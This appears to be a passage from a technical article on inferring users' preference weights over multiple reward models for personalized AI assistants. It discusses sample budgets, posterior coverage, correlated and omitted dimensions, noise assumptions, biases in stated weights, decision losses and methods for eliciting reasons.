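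These budgets understate the number of judgments needed, because they count only the pairs on which the simulated user made the same choice in both orders. If half the pairs passed this filter, 10 usable comparisons would require 20 pairs and 40 judgments.

An early gain in output quality doesn't mean BPM has found the weights. In the earlier coverage test, the prior alone, which uses no answers, gave 90% intervals for w/τ that were just as accurate as BPM's and slightly narrower.

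| Interval | Coverage, 10 comparisons | Average width | Coverage, 25 comparisons | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPM's posterior | 88.9% | 0.176 | 89.2% | 0.191 |
| Prior alone | 89.8% | 0.171 | 89.9% | 0.171 |

In further simulations with up to 100 comparisons, the posterior intervals for the weights themselves were still about 92% to 100% as wide as the prior intervals.

This is because, with BPM's rescaled score differences and τ at its prior median of 2, one answer gives at most 0.25 units of Fisher information about moving weight from one reward to another. Even if all 100 answers concerned the same two rewards, the standard error would be at least 0.2, while the prior standard deviation of each weight in the radiology library is only 0.07.

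Good average coverage can also hide misses on the weight that matters most, as Shen and colleagues warn. In one simulation, a single reward had a true weight of 0.8 and the others shared the rest. Average coverage ranged from 93.6% to 96.6% across tasks and budgets, above the 90% target. But if the intervals missed the large weight every time and contained all the small ones, coverage would be 15 out of 16 (93.8%) for stories and 28 out of 29 (96.6%) for summaries. The match suggests that BPM nearly always missed the large weight.

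The intervals' coverage fell to between 71% and 77% when the fitted prior was twice as concentrated around equal weights as the distribution the users were drawn from.

### Better outputs before accurate weights

The summarization results show how much the two goals can differ. Shen and colleagues fitted coefficients to three different samples of each simulated user's choices, then compared sets of coefficients by adding up the absolute differences between them. A total of 0 means two sets are identical, and 2 is the maximum.

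| Comparisons | Disagreement, BPM | Disagreement, adapted Spectral Souping | Adapted Spectral Souping's win rate against BPM | Gain from ranking models with BPM's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 1.83 | 67.9% | 0.5 points |
| 25 | 0.11 | 1.50 | 82.5% | 0.5 points |
| 50 | 0.30 | 1.38 | 77.1% | 1.7 points |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 75.7% | 2.9 points |
| 250 | 0.40 | 0.46 | – | 8.0 points |
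| 500 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 49.8% | 31.3 points |

BPM's coefficients agree closely after ten comparisons because they have barely moved from the equal merge, so this early agreement isn't evidence that they are accurate. The coefficients disagree more as the answers begin to outweigh the prior, and start to agree again after 100 comparisons.

With ten comparisons, Adapted Spectral Souping learns almost completely different coefficients from different samples of the same user's choices. Its outputs still beat BPM's in about two thirds of the contests that have a winner.

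The last column shows the gain from selecting a finished model with BPM's weights instead of equal weights, extending the earlier test. The gain is negligible at ten comparisons and large only at 500, so a use that depends on the weights themselves needs far more answers than merging does.

One likely reason for the early gains is that many rewards are nearly interchangeable. If two measures of word overlap reward nearly the same summaries, they rarely rank a pair of outputs differently. The answers therefore provide little information about how to divide the weight between them, but a wrong division also does little harm. The harm could grow if the developer later adds models whose outputs the two measures rank differently.

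Another possible reason is that all the users share some tastes, so a few choices may be enough to move away from an equal merge that nobody likes. Shen and colleagues tested whether simulated users prefer their own model to another user's, but only after 500 comparisons, so we don't know how much of the gain at ten came from learning individual tastes.

### When ten answers are enough

By the halving formula, n error-free answers can narrow each of d − 1 free directions to 2^(−n/(d−1)) of its original width. Ten answers leave 3% of the width with AMPLe's three dimensions (two free directions), 31% with the six free coefficients in one of PReF's experiments, and 78% with 29 radiology rewards. Noise in the answers would leave more width in each case. Ten well-chosen answers can therefore give a fair estimate of the weights for two or three dimensions, but not for 29.

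The number of answers needed also depends on where the prior comes from. If earlier users' weights on thoroughness have a standard deviation of 0.1, then for a typical newcomer that prior carries as much information as about three answers comparing A with C, or 36 comparing C with D. PReF instead uses earlier users to find a few dimensions, then fits a newcomer's choices on them.

The methods were also tested on different things. With ten answers from a user, PReF produced responses that a judge preferred to unpersonalized ones, which doesn't require accurate coefficients. UserAlign can likewise find a good response in a pool of 20 after about 5 to 21 questions without working out the 64 numbers in a user's taste vector. AMPLe is the only one of these methods whose developers compared its estimates with known weights after ten answers and found the estimates nearly right, and it had only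 three weights to estimate.

A developer can reasonably use weights inferred from ten answers to adjust what an assistant writes, after checking that the result beats the average setting for all users. Before telling a user that they are "60% thoroughness", the developer should check that the posterior over the weights is clearly narrower than the prior.

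## How weights are misread and what the error costs

A posterior over weights can be narrow and still be centred on the wrong value. This error matters to the user only if it changes the output they get, and it matters more the worse that output is for them.

### Options that differ in several ways at once

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume the student wants small classes, not that they prefer names early in the alphabet. A Bradley–Terry model does not include this common-sense knowledge, so it treats every difference between the options as a possible reason for the choice.

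The problem gets worse when two dimensions usually rise and fall together. Suppose the score differences on two dimensions have the same spread and a correlation of ρ. The user's answers then give information about the sum of the two coefficients roughly in proportion to 1 + ρ, and about their difference, which determines the trade-off, roughly in proportion to 1 − ρ. To reach the same precision as with uncorrelated dimensions, a user has to answer about 2.5 times as many questions when ρ = 0.6, and about ten times as many when ρ = 0.9.

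Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) measured the effect in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* with an artificial user who weighted truthfulness at 1/4 and following instructions at 3/4. They trained reward models on this user's choices between texts, varying the correlation between the two qualities, then tested the models on pairs where the correlation was negative.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy with the correlation reversed |
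|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who checked only similar pairs would hardly notice a problem. In UltraFeedback, the collection of rated responses that supplied the texts, the two qualities have a correlation of 0.63. More data would eventually separate them, since the correlation isn't perfect.

A related problem arises when people write their own prompts, because what they want affects both what they ask and which answer they pick. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated one group that wrote ordinary requests and judged answers only on helpfulness, and another that wrote requests meant to provoke harmful answers and judged only on harmlessness. All three of their reward models were just under 55% accurate at predicting one group's choices on the other group's prompts. An assistant that has learned someone's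 weights only from work requests could fail in the same way on their private requests.

### A dimension that nobody scored

An unmeasured quality can shift the weight on a measured one, as with the user who always picked answers containing a worked example and was assigned a weight of 0.71 on thoroughness. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives the general formula for models whose effects add up and which minimize squared error:

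fitted effect of X = true effect of X + average effect of the omitted Z, given X.

A Bradley–Terry fit behaves similarly, though the formula isn't exact. Suppose a user's coefficient on brevity is 2 and their coefficient on formality, which nobody scores, is −4. If answers gain 0.75 points of formality, on average, for each point of brevity, the fitted coefficient on brevity is about 2 − 4 × 0.75 = −1, so the system treats a user who likes short answers as someone who dislikes them. Leaving out one term has the same effect in *Two base rates, two weights* (2026), which studies how people combine base rates with evidence. The true weights there are 0.2 and 0.7, and the recovered weight is about −0.51.

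The 0.75 comes from the questions, not the user, so a different pool of answers would give the same person a different error. A designer can reduce the error by choosing pairs in which short answers are casual as often as formal. Asking more questions from the original pool reduces only the random part of the error, as *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) found in simulations with a fixed error in the measured features. The same should apply to a reward model for thoroughness that mostly measures length.

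### Mismatched scales

A correct weight becomes wrong if the units of one score change. Suppose a user of the four-setting assistant has w = 0.55 and should get setting B. The developer then replaces the thoroughness model, which scored out of one, with a model that scores out of ten, but keeps the stored weights. Thoroughness now counts for 5.5 per old unit and brevity for 0.45, equivalent to a weight of 0.92 on thoroughness, so the assistant switches to A. To preserve the user's trade-off, the developer must divide the weight on thoroughness by ten and rescale the weights to sum to one.

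Standardizing the rewards doesn't remove the problem if the developer standardizes again on a new set of outputs. If brevity varies half as much in the new outputs, one standard deviation of brevity is worth half as much to the user, so the developer has to halve its weight.

### A wrong assumption about noise

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied what happens when a robot assumes the wrong value of β, the person's reliability. They conclude that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it, and advise designers to err on the low side.

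The four-setting assistant shows why overestimating the user's consistency is dangerous after only a few answers. Suppose the user with w = 0.55 mistakenly clicks C instead of B. Starting from a uniform prior, the posterior still gives a 22% chance that w is above 0.429 if we assume τ = 0.1. If we assume τ = 0.01, that chance falls to 2%, so the system is nearly certain that w is below 0.429 when it is actually 0.55.

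But underestimating reliability can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the same user compares many pairs that score like B and C, and their true τ is 0.1. They pick B about 70% of the time. If the system assumes τ = 0.2, it has to infer a larger difference in value to explain that 70%, so its estimate of 0.671 is twice as far from the tie point of 0.429 as the true weight is, and the assistant wrongly selects A. Assuming τ = 0.05 would give 0.489, and the assistant would correctly select B.

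Even for a person who never errs, the true reward does not always maximize the likelihood, though Ghosal and colleagues claim that it does, whatever reliability the robot assumes. Our user prefers B to A, and the likelihood of that single choice is highest at w = 0 for any finite, positive β. Their proof uses only the value of the chosen option and drops the denominator of the likelihood, which also depends on the weights. The advice to err low therefore suits a few answers better than a long record, where it is safer to estimate the noise along with the weights.

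In a test with seven people, fitting β to each person helped when they steered a robot using a deliberately slippery interface. It made no difference when they answered comparison questions, which they did almost perfectly.

A person's reliability may also vary from one answer to the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a language model estimate the probability D that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, and set

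β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of D at which the discount takes hold and k sets how abruptly it does. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. Models trained this way picked the biased response less often, even when three quarters of the training choices favoured it. Their test questions had a correct or least biased answer, though. Nobody can say that a user's fondness for long answers is incorrect, so a system that discounted such choices might be discarding the taste it was supposed to learn.

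### Biases in the weights people state

Asking people for their weights avoids having to interpret their choices, but decision analysts have found several regular errors in the answers. The best documented is that people pay too little attention to ranges. As in the flight example, the weight on price, relative to the other weights, should change in proportion to the range of prices. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) tested two methods and found that people adjusted less than this with both. Their average adjustment was 0.34 on an index from 0 (none) to 1 (full), according to a survey of such experiments in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009).

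Monat shows the consequences with a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The cars are an Accord at $16,100, a Saturn at $16,000 and a Cavalier at $15,900. Each attribute is rescaled so that the worst car gets 0 and the best gets 10. The Accord is the best on everything except price.

| Weight on price | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|
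| 0.70 (no adjustment for range) | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| 0.51 (index of 0.62) | 4.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| 0.18 (full adjustment) | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

We calculated these totals from Monat's weights and scores. Without adjustment, saving $200 outweighs everything else about the Accord. Even a buyer who adjusts much more than people usually do still gets the Cavalier.

The index depends heavily on how people are asked about their weights. In Fischer's (1995) experiments, reported in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, it was 0.12 when people stated importance directly. Monat gives 0.62 for swing weighting, in which people judge how much a change from the worst to the best value is worth, and 0.63 to 0.78 for questions about explicit trade-offs. These results favour showing users concrete outputs. Monat prefers to keep people's weights and fix the scales instead,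 with end points from each person's own experience, such as $4,000 and $6,000 for a television.

People also give a quality more weight if the list breaks it into parts. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had people weight three objectives described by three to six attributes, and people gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. The effect was somewhat smaller when the weights came from judgments of whole options. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* explains the splitting bias as people starting from equal weights and adjusting too little.

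If we split thoroughness into detail, examples and sources, for instance, equal weights put 0.75 on thoroughness and 0.25 on brevity. A user whose true weight on thoroughness is 0.55, but who adjusts only a third of the way from 0.75, stops at 0.68 and gets A. A prior that treats all rewards alike has a similar effect without any human error. When four of 29 radiology rewards are versions of BLEU, this prior puts 14% of the expected weight on BLEU, compared with 4% if there were only one version.

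A developer shouldn't correct every user for splitting, though. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, point out that group averages tend towards equal weights anyway, so they don't establish that any particular person has the bias.

Trade-off questions also introduce bias. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, asked 336 people to trade off three attributes of an apartment. The weights shifted depending on whether every question used the person's most important attribute or their least important one as the reference. Using both reduced the bias. A system that compares every quality with brevity could therefore get different weights from one that compares every quality with thoroughness.

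### What a wrong weight costs

Let J(w) be the outcome the system selects for weights w, and let V(w) = w · J(w) be its weighted sum, the best attainable at those weights. If the user's true weights are w\* and the system uses ŵ, the user loses

L = V(w\*) − w\* · J(ŵ).

The loss is never negative, because J(w\*) is by definition the best outcome at w\*. There is also an upper limit. At the estimated weights, J(ŵ) scores at least as well as J(w\*), so ŵ · (J(ŵ) − J(w\*)) is zero or more. Adding this to L gives

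L ≤ (w\* − ŵ) · (J(w\*) − J(ŵ)).

The loss is at most the error in the weights multiplied by the resulting change in the outcome. On a smooth, outward-bulging front, a small error in the weights changes the outcome roughly in proportion, so the loss is second order, and halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter. If the attainable outcomes are separate points, the outcome doesn't change until the estimate crosses a switching point, and then it changes by a fixed amount.

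The table compares the four-setting assistant with a smooth front, the quarter circle thoroughness² + brevity² = 1. The user has w\* = 0.55, and the best attainable value is 0.655 with the four settings and 0.711 on the circle.

| Estimated w | Selected setting | Loss, four settings | Loss, smooth front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | C | 0.085 | 0.031 |
| 0.60 | B | 0 | 0.003 |
| 0.65 | B | 0 | 0.013 |
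| 0.70 | A | 0.070 | 0.028 |
| 0.75 | A | 0.070 | 0.047 |
| 0.90 | A | 0.070 | 0.114 |

If the estimate is 0.65, this user loses nothing, but at 0.70 they lose 0.07, about a tenth of the value they could have had. Higher estimates don't increase the loss, because A is the last setting in that direction. The size of the loss depends on the user. Someone with w\* = 0.66 is almost indifferent between A and B, so they lose only 0.004 if the estimate is 0.70.

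With more dimensions, the direction of an error can matter more than its size. Moving 0.1 of the weight from one version of BLEU to another would rarely change which summary ranks first, but moving it from clinical accuracy to BLEU might. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about omitted factors, where the loss depends on how the error affects the final decision, not only on the error's size. Many of the experiments report the distance between estimated and true weights, which is therefore a poor guide to what users lose.

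### When rough weights are good enough

Decision analysts have long known that results often change little over a wide range of weights, which they call a flat maximum. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the best-known case for rough weights in a 1979 article, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reporting that equal weights often predicted outcomes such as academic success better than expert judges, provided each variable counted in the right direction. Monat likewise says that the final decision usually stays the same even when people adjust their weights poorly for ranges.

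Dawes's argument that equal weights are nearly as good as the right ones works best when the dimensions are positively correlated, so that an option that is good on one is usually good on the others. If the argument holds, there is little point in asking a user a hundred questions. For example, suppose a user gives two standardized dimensions weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the correlation between the dimensions is 0.6, the user's scores and equal-weight scores have a correlation of 0.96, and it hardly matters which we use. If the dimensions have a correlation of −0.6, the correlation between the scores drops to 0.64.

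On a two-dimensional preference front, the correlation between the dimensions must be negative, because an option that was better on both would dominate the other. For the four settings, it is −0.97. Rough weights may therefore be enough to remove bad answers from a pool where some answers are better than others in every way, but not enough to choose among the good ones that remain. For the four-setting assistant, equal weights select B, which is right for a user with w\* = 0.55 but leaves one with w\* = 0.9 worse off by about 0.14 and one with w\* = 0.1 worse off by about 0.23.

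Equal weights also fail if a weight has the wrong sign. Monat's car example shows that they can fail, too, when the options differ little on the attribute with most of the weight.

### Acting on uncertain weights

A system usually has a posterior over weights, and has to pick one output. If the user's values are a weighted sum, it can simply act on the posterior mean, because the expected value of an outcome r is

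E[w · r] = E[w] · r.

The outcome with the highest expected value is therefore the one that is best at the average weights, and the shape of the posterior makes no difference. (This assumes that a unit of value means the same under every candidate weight vector, which the rule that weights sum to one settles by convention.)

Suppose the posterior gives a 60% chance that w is 0.8 and a 40% chance that it is 0.1. A developer who uses the most probable weight would choose A, which has an expected value of 0.564. Using the mean weight, 0.52, would lead to B, which has an expected value of 0.652. B isn't the best setting at either weight, but if w is 0.1 it scores 0.61, while A scores only 0.27. This argument applies to choosing among outcomes that a developer has measured, not to choosing merge coefficients, for which Shen and colleagues' simulated users preferred maximum-likelihood estimates.

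Averaging stops working when the user has a threshold. Suppose a user wants as much thoroughness as possible, but has no use for an answer whose brevity falls below a limit. The system assigns equal probability to limits of 0.5 and 0.7. At the average limit of 0.6, B looks best, but it has a 50% chance of missing the actual limit, so its expected utility is 0.35. D meets both limits and has a utility of 0.48. The system has to calculate each setting's expected utility over the whole posterior instead of averaging the limits first.

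The posterior mean can also be the wrong choice when one kind of error is much worse than the other, as it may be with harmlessness. Suppose a permissive setting scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.5 on harmlessness, and a cautious one scores 0.6 and 0.8. The posterior probability is 60% that the user's weight on harmlessness is 0.3 and 40% that it is 0.7. The mean is 0.46, which selects the permissive setting. Choosing the wrong setting lowers the user's weighted score by 0.12 in either case, so the expected loss is 0.048 for the permissive setting and 0.072 for the cautious one. If wrongly choosing the permissive setting also harms other people, and the developer counts that loss three times as heavily, the permissive setting's expected loss rises to 0.144 and the cautious one is better. The developer can also set a minimum level of harmlessness that no user's weights can override.

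### Asking for reasons

If several explanations fit a user's choice, the system can ask the user which one is right. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every training pair the large box is red and the small one blue, so the choices alone can't show whether the person cares about size or colour. A short reason, such as "because it picks up the large box", shows that the person cares about size.

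Their method, ReCouPLe, turns the reason into an embedding ψ and splits the embedding φ of each robot run into two parts:

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

The first part lies along the reason, and the second contains everything else. Training requires the first part to explain the person's choice. The stricter version also pushes the second part to give both runs the same reward, so that colour can't explain the choice.

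Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained on simulated cubes whose size and colour always matched, then swapped the colours. The table shows how often the learned reward was higher for the correct run in a picking task.

| Training | Accuracy after the colour swap |
|---|---|
| Choices only, one task | 54.0% |
| Choices only, two tasks | 60.0% |
| Choices and reasons | 82.0% |
| Choices, with reasons for a quarter of them | 78.3% |

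When the robot worked from images, a model trained on choices from a single task was 16.7% accurate, far below chance, because it had learned to follow the colour. Adding reasons and a second task raised accuracy to 70.7%. With four tasks, however, training with reasons scored slightly below training on choices alone in one of them.

A quarter of the reasons achieved most of the gain, which suggests an assistant could ask "why?" only occasionally. One remark from the user who wants worked examples would reveal a dimension that no number of further clicks could. However, a program wrote all the reasons in these tests. In the cube tasks they were always true, whereas people sometimes give the reason that sounds best rather than the true one.

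### Showing people what the system inferred

A system can also show the user its inferences and let them make corrections, which takes less effort than writing a reason. In the method of Wojtowicz and colleagues, a language model first lists reasons someone might choose each option in a domain, then condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. After each choice, the system shows its inferences on the three dimensions where the chosen option stands out most, for example that the person loves emotional depth. In one version, the user keeps or removes each statement. In the other, they can move it to any of five levels, from "prefer to skip" to "love".

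The edits don't overwrite the estimate. The system averages them into a vector θ̄ and finds the coefficients θ that minimize

−log L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²,

where L is the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the choices, λ is the penalty on large coefficients and μ is the influence of the edits.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, each making 20 choices. Using the named dimensions instead of the same number of random directions raised accuracy on held-out choices by 8.1 percentage points for the dilemmas and 6.8 for the films. The table shows what the edits added to those gains. Participants also compared summaries of their preferences produced with and without the edits, and positive numbers mean they preferred the edited summary.

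| Choices | Kind of edit | Change in accuracy, points | Preference for edited summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Keep or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Moral dilemmas | Five levels | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films | Keep or remove | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Films | Five levels | +2.6 | +1.37 |

Edits improved accuracy in three of the four cases, and people preferred the edited summary in all four. For films, keeping or removing statements did not reliably change accuracy, yet people clearly preferred the result. A developer therefore can't take a user's approval of a profile as evidence that it predicts their choices.

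The edits helped most after only a few choices and helped less as choices accumulated. On the dilemmas, accuracy was highest when μ was smaller than the value used during the experiment, so the system had been giving the edits too much influence. This fits the older findings on stated weights, since someone who moves a statement from "like" to "love" is stating a weight and can make the same errors.

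Wojtowicz and colleagues also derived 15 dimensions for responses from language models, including conciseness, structure and depth, but didn't test them with people. Those dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with about 15% for films and dilemmas. The statement an assistant's users most want to correct may therefore be missing from the list.
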